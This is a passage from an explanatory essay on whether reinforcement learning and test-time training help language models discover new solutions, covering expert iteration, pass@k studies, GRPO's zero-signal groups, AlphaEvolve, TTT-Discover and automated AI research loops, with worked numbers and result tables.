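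Sharpening can still be useful. If D were the only correct answer, the same procedure would raise its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1. But the loop would first have to find D by sampling the base model, so retraining would play no part in the discovery.

The procedure can also lose answers when the number of attempts is limited. A batch of 64 attempts would almost certainly not contain D, and a model trained on the batch's correct answers would give only B. Even if D is a much faster program than B, a verifier that only passes or fails programs scores them the same, so training would not favor keeping D.

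Real training can do more than this because a model uses the same weights for many problems. Practising on short problems might make the model more reliable at each step and so able to solve longer ones, as in Wang and colleagues' five-step example. GPT-J's progress in addition fits this pattern, since one procedure for carrying digits works for sums of any length. A loop can also get past the limits of the four-answer example by using a search that finds better answers than the model would by sampling.

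### Search that outperforms the model

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called this second method expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. A neural network, the "apprentice", proposes moves instantly, while a tree search, the "expert", examines thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the improved apprentice then guides the expert's next searches.

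During a search, the expert repeatedly tries the move a with the highest value of

r(a)/n(a) + c√(log N / n(a)) + w·π(a)/(n(a) + 1)

where n(a) is the number of times it has tried the move, r(a) is the number of those tries that led to a win, N is the total number of tries from this position, and π(a) is the probability the apprentice gives the move. The constants c and w set the weight of the last two terms. The first term favours moves that have won, the second favours moves the search has neglected, and the third favours moves the apprentice likes. The third term fades as the search gathers evidence of its own.

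This means the search can come to favour a move that the apprentice rated as unlikely. Suppose the apprentice gives a familiar move a probability of 50% and an unusual move 1%, and w is 100, as in the Hex experiments. The familiar move's bonus is still 0.5 after 99 tries, while the unusual move's is 0.1 after nine. After 999 tries, the familiar move's bonus falls to 0.05. If the familiar move wins 45% of the time and the unusual move wins 80%, the search will now favour the unusual move and give it most of the remaining tries.

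The apprentice then learns to match the share of tries that each move received. If the unusual move received 80% of them, training pushes its probability from 1% towards 80%. Filtering the apprentice's own games could also raise that probability, but only after the apprentice happened to play the move and win. Learning these shares made the network about 50 Elo points stronger than learning only the move the search finally chose, enough to win about 57% of games between the two.

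The cycle worked in Hex. A network trained to imitate the basic search won 87 of 162 games against it. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of games against the basic search, while the basic search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Their final program, which learned without human games, beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program.

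AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known system of this kind. It starts from random play, knowing only the rules. Its network outputs a probability for each move, called its policy, and an estimate of who will win. Its tree search uses that estimate instead of playing each continuation to the end. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes how AlphaZero uses the search to improve on its policy, then trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of its games against itself. As the network's estimates improve, the search gets stronger and produces better games to learn from. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi.

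Anthony and colleagues point out that each round can gain at most the difference in strength between the search and the network. The loop therefore stops improving when search no longer finds better moves than the network chooses without it. In a board game, search can keep helping for a long time because the rules determine exactly what follows each move and who has won. A language model working on a research question usually has no such simulator. STaR uses a fixed answer key in place of search, which can rule out the model's attempts but can't generate a better one.

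### Whether the retrained model can solve more problems

Most RLVR on language models resembles filtering more than AlphaZero's search, so the four-answer example suggests a test. If training only sharpens, the base model should be able to solve the same problems when it has enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To reduce the effect of luck, they draw a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate for each problem

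pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k attempts misses every correct one. If 2 of 256 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 0.8% and pass@128 is 75%.

Training can improve a model's pass@1 but worsen its pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it solves eight of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 80%.

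Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many models, including Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared models before and after RLVR training on six mathematics benchmarks, three programming benchmarks and two that combine mathematics with images. The trained models led at small k, but their starting versions caught up as k rose into the tens or hundreds, and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

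They also followed one model during training. Qwen2.5-7B practised on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO, and they tested it on those problems and on 821 others of the same kind:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
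| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's first-attempt accuracy on the problems it practised more than quadrupled, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell slightly. Over the last 300 training steps, its accuracy on other problems hardly improved, and the share of those it could solve in 256 attempts fell by more than four percentage points.

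In two tests, the trained models solved fewer problems than their starting versions, and almost none that the starting versions had not solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once and the trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting version solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting version had not solved.

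Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current RLVR can achieve. Their evidence that training adds little is stronger than their evidence that it takes ability away. They trained models with six RLVR algorithms on the same 2,000 problems, and all six slightly outperformed the base model on MATH-500 with 256 attempts per problem. On the 821 problems not used in training, three of the six finished marginally ahead of the base model. The comparison also depends on the number of attempts, as Wu and colleagues' graph-colouring test showed.

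Training makes a model's output less varied, but this explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

In Go, by contrast, self-play keeps improving a policy without an obvious ceiling. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves, so random exploration from scratch would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes success possible by concentrating the model on sensible text. But it also keeps exploration close to familiar reasoning, because most departures from that reasoning produce nonsense, which training suppresses.

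By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, beat its base model at every k tested. So a small model can learn new reasoning from a stronger one, but finding such reasoning without help is difficult.

### The objection about lucky answers

Large values of k give a model many chances to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model could therefore look as capable as a trained model despite much worse reasoning.

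Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The measure uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each one several times and inspected some of the hardest cases themselves.

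One study compared the base version of Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by RLVR. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the solutions.

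The advantage was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found correct reasoning, and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too different from the training problems, which were all math problems with whole-number answers.

They also offer a mathematical reason why a reward for right answers should favour right reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and q the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage is

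(1 − q)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and −q(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and q is 0.2, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of about 1.46 and faulty reasoning about −0.36. As long as α is larger than β, training increases the share of correct reasoning.

This result is compatible with sharpening, since it describes how training shifts probability between kinds of reasoning the model already produces. The experimental gap at 1,024 attempts is better evidence that training does more than sharpen, but it comes from one pair of models and relies on a language model as judge.

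There is also evidence that guessing was not the main reason the base models caught up. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported gains from RLVR at up to 1,024 attempts and a lasting lead on one programming benchmark. Whether the base model catches up seems to depend on the training and the problems, so neither study settles the question for RLVR in general.

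How much this dispute matters for a discovery loop depends on the verifier. A proof found by luck is still valid if it passes a proof checker. But if the verifier checks only a final number, training may reinforce faulty methods that won't carry over to the next problem. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training of the 32-billion-parameter model, it eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of the reasoning behind those answers was still flawed.

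### Why a group of failures gives no signal

A discovery loop most needs to learn from the hardest problems, but under GRPO these problems can contribute nothing to training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A problem's contribution is the sum of advantage × ∇ log p over its group of rollouts. If every rollout fails, every reward is 0 and so is the group's mean, which makes every advantage 0 (a tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero). The sum is then zero whatever the rollouts contain, so even a near miss has no effect on the model.

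A group in which every rollout succeeds also gives no signal, for the same reason. Only a mixed group does. If each of G rollouts independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With 16 rollouts, this chance is almost 100% when p is one half, 15% when p is 1%, and 0.16% when p is 1 in 10,000. In the last case, it would take on average about 625 groups on the same problem to get one the model can learn from. That group would probably contain a single success, with an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, while each failure would have an advantage of about −0.26.

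The zero applies only to the reward from that one problem. Training on other problems still changes the shared weights and may enable the model to solve the hard one. A run of failures also doesn't show that p is zero. If a model fails 256 times in a row, p could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The loop needs some way to raise p from almost nothing to a level at which mixed groups become common.

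### Partial credit and a sudden jump

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) raised p by rewarding partial success. They wanted problems that could not have been in any model's training data, so they invented a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a computer game from 2010. In the game, the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the strips of coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

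The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 742 such puzzles and tested it on 100 others. Before training, it solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as the derivation predicts. They then used two stages:

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. If one program passed six of ten tests and another passed four, the first got a higher reward, although both would have scored zero under pass-or-fail. This reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, with hardly any programs fully correct.
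2. The reward became pass-or-fail. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate suddenly shot up, and the model ended up solving the whole family.

Researchers call a sudden leap after a long flat period "grokking". Neither the partial-credit stage nor the second stage was enough alone. Partial credit can reward a dead end, since a program that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which acceptance is right. But partial credit made complete successes frequent enough for the second stage to use. Each training step involved 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would supply about four correct programs per step.

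These results are strong evidence of a practical gain in ability. The base model failed in all 12,800 attempts on the test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below roughly 1 in 4,000. The trained model solved puzzles with patterns it had not practised, so it had learned a method rather than a list of answers. The base model may still have assigned correct programs some tiny probability, but it could not solve these puzzles in any practical sense.

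Partial credit did not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program. Starting with easier puzzles worked in some cases. Practice on recognising repeated colour patterns prepared the model for the main family, but practice on tapes that encode numbers did not, although the two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult. Somebody therefore had to know, or find by trial, which easier puzzles would prepare the model for the hard ones.

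Two other changes made the jump come earlier. In one, the system showed the model up to three of its own recent successes on the same puzzle. In the other, it also showed the model which tests it had failed. However, showing past successes slowed later progress, and the feedback on failed tests made training less stable.

Sun and colleagues also tested how far a newly learned skill extends. They trained the same model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving shapes, and gave it only basic versions of six kinds of problem. The trained model solved 50–75% of slightly harder versions but fewer than 10% of the hardest. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, up from almost none. It still solved almost no problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a path that repeats perfectly. Training thus gave the model skills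 it could combine, but not the new idea that the unfamiliar problems required. Combining skills could sustain a discovery loop by itself for a while, because each combined skill can become part of a larger one.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

Some researchers suspect that RLVR looks like mere sharpening because most experiments stop too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer. According to Sun and colleagues, the model improved on puzzles the base model had handled badly, such as one built from letters arranged in two dimensions. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team saw new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. The ProRL team attributed earlier negative results to training that covered only one subject and ended before real exploration could begin.

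More training steps can't fully explain the gains, since the model that Yue and colleagues followed lost coverage as its training continued. That model was trained only on mathematics, so long training may need a wider range of tasks to be useful. Sun and colleagues note that large mixed training sets make it hard to tell where such gains come from, so they built single families of puzzles.

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues took a different approach, adding a little outside help to the training of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they first measured how many attempts, up to 256, the current model needed to solve each training problem. They then picked 20 to 43 problems that the model solved only after many attempts or not at all, and trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to them. Finally, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty,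 including enough solvable ones to avoid batches made up entirely of failures.

Averaged over the five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the retrained models' pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models'. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues also count 226 problems that the retrained models solved and the base models had not. Their totals imply that the retrained models failed on about 38 problems that the base models had solved.

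The size of the gain is uncertain. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one extra solution adds more than three points to a score. Some base models scored improbably low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge competition solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt. A setting that cut its answers short could explain this, and training might then have taught it to cope with that setting. Some reported figures also conflict. Qwen2.5-7B's first-attempt score on MATH-500 after the full training is 63.9% in one table but 46.1% in another, which lists 63.9% as the score for two attempts.

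Even if the gain is as large as reported, it doesn't show that a loop can extend its own abilities, because the new reasoning came from a teacher that could already solve the problems. A system working at the limit of human knowledge has no such teacher. The study also compares the full method only with the base model and ordinary RLVR, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the teacher's solutions rather than the choice of problems. The result does suggest that very little new reasoning is needed, since a few dozen solutions per round were apparently enough for GRPO to build on. A discovery loop might get those solutions from a long search or an archive, but the study didn't test this.

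### How far the results apply to the largest models

None of these comparisons between base and retrained language models tested a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. All of them used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the clearest case of new ability used one with 4 billion. Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR studies stay within this range because larger models cost too much.

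Larger models may respond differently. DeepSeek found that RLVR without worked examples succeeded with its large model but did not work well with a 32-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues explain that if a weak model's faulty reasoning reaches the right answer nearly as often as its sound reasoning, the reward barely distinguishes between them. A larger base model also has more rare successes for training to reinforce. But it already solves more problems with repeated sampling, which makes it harder to show that training has added anything.

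The closest result for a frontier model comes from Tehrani and colleagues, whose retrained GPT-5 wrote correct GPU kernels on its first attempt far more often. Sharpening alone could produce that improvement. Testing whether the model gained new ability would require sampling hundreds of kernels per problem from the original and retrained models, then checking whether the retrained model solves any problems that the original never does.

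## Retraining on one unsolved problem

A system that works on a single unsolved problem needs only one answer better than any known so far, even if all its other attempts are useless. This changes what the loop should reward. Retraining also may not be worth the trouble, since a good search with an unchanged model might find the same answer.

### AlphaEvolve: search with a fixed model

AlphaEvolve is the best-known system that searches without retraining. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced it as an agent that combines language models with automatic evaluators. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows:

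1. The system draws earlier programs from its database and builds prompts from them.
2. Language models write changes to the code.
3. The evaluator compiles and scores the new programs.
4. The highest-ranking correct programs go back into the database, which uses MAP-Elites or separate "island" populations to keep them varied.

A good program affects later attempts only by appearing in their prompts. The model's weights stay as they were.

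People still do much of the setup for the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They discovered many of these details only when the first results arrived.

AlphaEvolve has produced results in areas ranging from pure mathematics to data centres. According to Znews' *Google gây sốc*, it broke a 56-year-old record in matrix multiplication and raised the lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers by one each. The previous five bounds had stood for 6 to 20 years. The Ramsey number R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests at which a party must include either 3 who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers. AlphaEvolve raised its lower bound from 60 to 61, which means that a party of 60 can avoid both. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that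 other researchers used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

Garattoni reports in *Nova IA do Google é capaz de criar e aperfeiçoar algoritmos* that AlphaEvolve improved the software that manages Google's servers, saving 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also made the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, 1% faster. AlphaEvolve's discoveries therefore feed back into the development of its own underlying model, but the effect is small and passes through Google's engineers.

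Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on AlphaEvolve's first year, lists uses from physics to electricity grids. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and the system became generally available as a commercial product in July 2026.

The approach does not depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system with the same basic design, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Evidence for retraining therefore has to show that it outperforms a capable search that doesn't change the model.

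### TTT-Discover and its definition of a discovery

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, compare a fixed-model search to a student who never internalises the ideas behind an assignment. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains the model on its own attempts while it works on the problem. ("TTT" stands for test-time training.)

They define a discovery as an event in which the system finds a solution s with

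R(s) > r_sota

where R(s) is the solution's score and r_sota is the best score anyone has reached. The larger the difference, the more significant they consider the discovery. This makes a discovery easy to recognise, but it leaves out everything the score doesn't measure. A contest program that wins by a hair counts as a discovery, while a new idea that scores slightly below the record does not, even if it is a stepping stone to a much better solution. The definition also says nothing about how hard the solution was for the model to reach.

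Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this goal because it maximises the average reward. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a GPU kernel whose record running time is 2,000 microseconds. Reaching 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but if the reward is the inverse of the running time, that breakthrough earns only about 5% more than matching the record. A policy can raise its average reward more easily by avoiding bad kernels.

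TTT-Discover instead maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)]

where E is the average over the model's attempts from one starting point and β sets how strongly the objective favours the best of them. In training, each attempt gets the exponential weight that Feng and colleagues' curiosity method also uses,

w = e^(βR) / E[e^(βR)]

and the advantage w − 1, less a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

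Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 3 and 4. The table shows their advantages, leaving out the penalty. Under the average objective, the advantage is the reward minus the mean reward.

| Reward | Average objective | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −1.67 | −0.16 | −0.89 | −0.99 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.03 | −0.22 | −0.64 |
| 4 | +1.33 | +0.13 | +1.12 | +1.64 |

The attempt that earned 3 is above average, so the average objective reinforces it. At β = 2, training suppresses it almost as strongly as it suppresses the worst attempt, and the best attempt gets 88% of the total weight. When β is very small, the pattern is the same as under the average objective but about ten times weaker.

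No single β works throughout a run. Late in the search, the rewards are close together. At β = 2, three attempts with rewards of 3.98, 3.99 and 4.00 get advantages of only about −0.02, 0 and +0.02, so the model would learn very little from them. Raising β to 200 would clearly favor the best attempt, with advantages of −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, but a high β makes training unstable at the start. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting point to limit how far the reweighting shifts the policy.

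### Choosing where to start

TTT-Discover also keeps earlier solutions in an archive and asks the model to improve on one of them. To choose a starting point s, it gives each stored solution the score

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

and prefers high scores. Q(s) is the best reward of any attempt made from s, or the reward of s itself if the system has not yet started from it. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. T is the number of expansions so far, n(s) counts those that began from s or its descendants, and c sets the weight of exploration. The rule is a relative of the one that guides AlphaZero's search.

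For example, let c be 1 and T be 99. A much-used solution with Q = 0.90, P = 0.02 and n = 49 scores 0.904. An untried one with Q = 0.80, P = 0.015 and n = 0 scores 0.95, so the system would start from it even though its Q and P are both lower.

Earlier rules of this kind used the average reward of the attempts made from a starting point. TTT-Discover uses the maximum, for the same reason that its objective favours the best attempt. If a starting point has led to nine broken programs and one excellent one, only the excellent one matters.

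### Set-up and results

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights on top of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each run had 50 training steps. At each step the model made 512 attempts, 64 from each of eight starting points. A full run included 25,600 attempts and cost about $500.

They tried the method on mathematics, GPU kernels, programming contests and a biological task. One mathematical problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal-sized sets so that the most common difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four different differences, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce −2 twice. Mathematicians want to know how small the count of the most common difference, divided by n, can be when n is very large.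 The system proposes a step function, which is a list of heights describing how densely one set fills each part of the range. A short calculation turns this function into a proven upper bound on that value. The two autocorrelation problems also use step functions and concern limits on how a function overlaps with shifted, mirrored copies of itself.

The table compares TTT-Discover with the best human result, the best result from another AI system, and the best of 25,600 independent samples from the unchanged model:

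| Task | Best human | Best other AI | 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Erdős's problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
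| TriMul kernel on an A100, microseconds (lower) | 4,532 | none | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| MLA kernel on an MI300X, microseconds (lower) | 1,654 | none | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| Fishing-net contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling contest, millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The kernels show the largest gains. On the A100 chip, the new kernel for TriMul, an operation in DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, took less than half as long as the best human entry. The reward had timed kernels only on the H100, so the improvement carried over to a chip not used in training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues claim a lead of more than 15% over people on every chip, but their own figures for the B200 (1,039 microseconds for the human kernel and 914 for the new one) show that the new kernel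 took only 12% less time.

Other margins are tiny. In the fishing-net contest, where the task is to draw a net that catches many target points and few penalty points, the system's program beat the best human by 65 points in 567,000, or about 0.01%. The system also started from an AI-written program that would already have placed fifth. The scheduling program beat the previous best AI program by about 0.005%. Either program would have won its contest, where only the ranking counts, but differences this small are weak evidence of a new level of ability.

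A small improvement can matter more in mathematics, since a proven bound is permanent and later results can build on it. The new bound on Erdős's problem is 0.013% below AlphaEvolve's. But the true value is known to lie above 0.379005, so the new bound narrows the range of possible values by about 2.5%. The improvement is also 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement over the human record.

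The size of a gain doesn't reliably show how new the idea is. The organisers of the kernel competition found that the TriMul kernel used a similar strategy to the best human entries, merging operations to reduce memory traffic, but implemented it better. The solution to Erdős's problem was less familiar. It used an asymmetric function with 600 steps, while AlphaEvolve's was symmetric and had 95.

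TTT-Discover did not set a record on every problem. It fell short of AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation problem and tied the best known results for packing circles into a square. On the MLA kernel, which an AI company uses to run its models, none of its programs beat the best human entry by a statistically significant margin. Those programs relied mostly on settings of a standard compiler, and the system had trained on a different chip because the right one wasn't available.

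Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the biological result, cautioned that a better score on such benchmarks may not bring new biological insight. The method also works only on problems where attempts earn graded scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave problems with a pass-or-fail reward, including most proofs, to future work.

### How much the retraining contributed

Independent sampling, with no retraining or archive, was enough to make a discovery on Erdős's problem by the definition above. The best of 25,600 attempts scored 0.380906, beating both the human record and AlphaEvolve. Its improvement over AlphaEvolve was more than a third as large as TTT-Discover's. But on TriMul, independent sampling never came near the human record.

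Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TriMul to test the parts of their method separately. All versions had the same number of attempts, and an H100 timed the results:

| Training objective | Starting points | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---:|
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| Favours the best, adjusted β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| No training | Archive | 2,061 |
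| Average reward | Archive | 1,986 |
| Favours the best, β fixed at 2 | Archive | 1,484 |
| Favours the best, adjusted β | Archive, simpler selection rule | 1,329 |
| Favours the best, adjusted β | Archive | 1,203 |

The archive helped most, cutting the kernel's running time by 61% even when the model wasn't trained. Without the archive, no kind of training helped much, because the model had to write a complete fast kernel in one attempt. When the archive was used, training for the average reward cut the remaining time by 4%, while training for the best attempt cut it by 42%, beating the human record of 1,371 microseconds.

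The table gives only the best kernel for each version and doesn't show how much repeated runs would differ. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention that an early lucky kernel helped the simpler selection rule, so the gap between 1,329 and 1,203 could be due to chance. They also didn't tune the weaker versions, and tuning might have improved them. Chance and lack of tuning are less likely to explain the large differences.

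ThetaEvolve, developed at about the same time, also retrains a model during an evolutionary search, but with a more standard form of reinforcement learning. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 1.50681 on the first autocorrelation problem. When it started from AlphaEvolve's construction instead, it improved the result from 1.50317 to 1.50314. TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 from scratch with a similar model and fewer attempts. On the second problem, TTT-Discover did only slightly better than ThetaEvolve (0.9472 against 0.9468). Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute TTT-Discover's better results to their objective and selection rule, although the two systems differ in other ways as well.

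In the best run on the first autocorrelation problem, the model built on its own improvements and on published ideas. It first improved standard optimisation methods until the bound was about 1.510. It then switched to linear programming, following ideas from the earlier human record, and reached 1.504. Finally, it found ways to concentrate on the few constraints that were limiting the bound. The researchers did not intervene, whereas AlphaEvolve's users had suggested some methods for this problem.

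### When training improves only the average

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from retraining. One component of the system proposes research ideas in ordinary language, and a second turns each idea into code, runs the experiment on GPUs and returns the score. "Execution-grounded" means that the reward for an idea comes from this experiment, not from how plausible the idea sounds.

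The system worked on two tasks. In the pre-training task, it had to shorten the time needed to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of accuracy. In the post-training task, it had to find a better method than GRPO for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Si and colleagues first tried evolutionary search with fixed models. Each round, the model received earlier ideas and their results. For part of the batch it combined the strengths of ideas that had beaten the baseline, and for the rest it had to propose something different. Ten rounds improved both tasks:

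| Version | Post-training accuracy | Pre-training time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

On pre-training, the system nearly halved the time, but the best human method in a public competition, as of December 2025, was still more than nine times as fast. On post-training, the system beat the best student on the same assignment in a Stanford course by 0.6 points. That small lead deserves little weight, because the system picked its best result from hundreds of ideas by their scores on one validation set.

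Of the three models, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over the ten rounds of search, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon levelled off. Sonnet found the winning post-training method in round 2 by simplifying GRPO and tuning its settings.

Si and colleagues then used GRPO to retrain Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on the results of its own ideas. On the post-training task, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. On the pre-training task, where the reward is 1 divided by the trained model's prediction error, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the best idea in each round did not improve on either task.

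The model learned to propose simple ideas that were likely to run. At the start of the pre-training run, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes: replacing one standard normalisation layer with another, and averaging the weights saved at different points in training. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model's reasoning also got shorter, probably because longer reasoning tended to accompany complicated ideas, which failed to run more often. Si and colleagues tried showing the model earlier attempts, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but they saw no clear gain in the first rounds and stopped these trials early.

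### Why the two experiments came out differently

The reward explains much of the collapse. Ideas that failed to run received a reward of 0. The unmodified pre-training method had an error of 3.255, so an idea that changed nothing received about 0.307. The best idea the search found had an error of 3.141 and would have received 0.318. Avoiding a crash therefore raised the reward about 27 times as much as the best improvement over the baseline would have. An idea as good as the best one would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to receive a higher average reward than an idea that always ran but changed nothing.

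The rise in the average may have come entirely from fewer crashes. If every idea that ran earned 0.307, an increase from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would raise the average from 0.194 to 0.246.

Rewards vary much more when they depend on a kernel's running time. TTT-Discover also gives zero reward for a broken attempt, but its best TriMul kernel received more than four times the reward of the best kernel from independent sampling.

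Changing the objective would help with the narrow spread of rewards. Suppose a crash earns 0, a harmless idea 0.307 and an excellent idea 0.318. Maximizing the average reward gives them advantages of −0.21, +0.10 and +0.11, so training reinforces the harmless idea almost as strongly as the excellent one. TTT-Discover's objective, with β at 200, gives −1.00, −0.70 and +1.70. Training then discourages the harmless idea as well as the crash, which reduces the push toward safe ideas.

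In the reinforcement learning runs, every attempt also began from the same baseline code, so an idea could not build on an earlier success. The fixed-model search let ideas build on each other, as TTT-Discover's archive does. The TriMul tests show the same contrast on a single task. Training for the average from scratch produced a best kernel hardly faster than the one from independent sampling.

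Other differences could matter too. The fixed-model search on research ideas used stronger models than the retraining did, so the study doesn't cleanly compare search with reinforcement learning. The retrained model was smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Each pre-training experiment took 25 minutes on eight GPUs. A good idea could also fail because the coding component implemented it badly. Neither study applied TTT-Discover's objective to these research tasks, which would be the most direct test of whether the objective prevents the collapse.

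### Large Discovery Models

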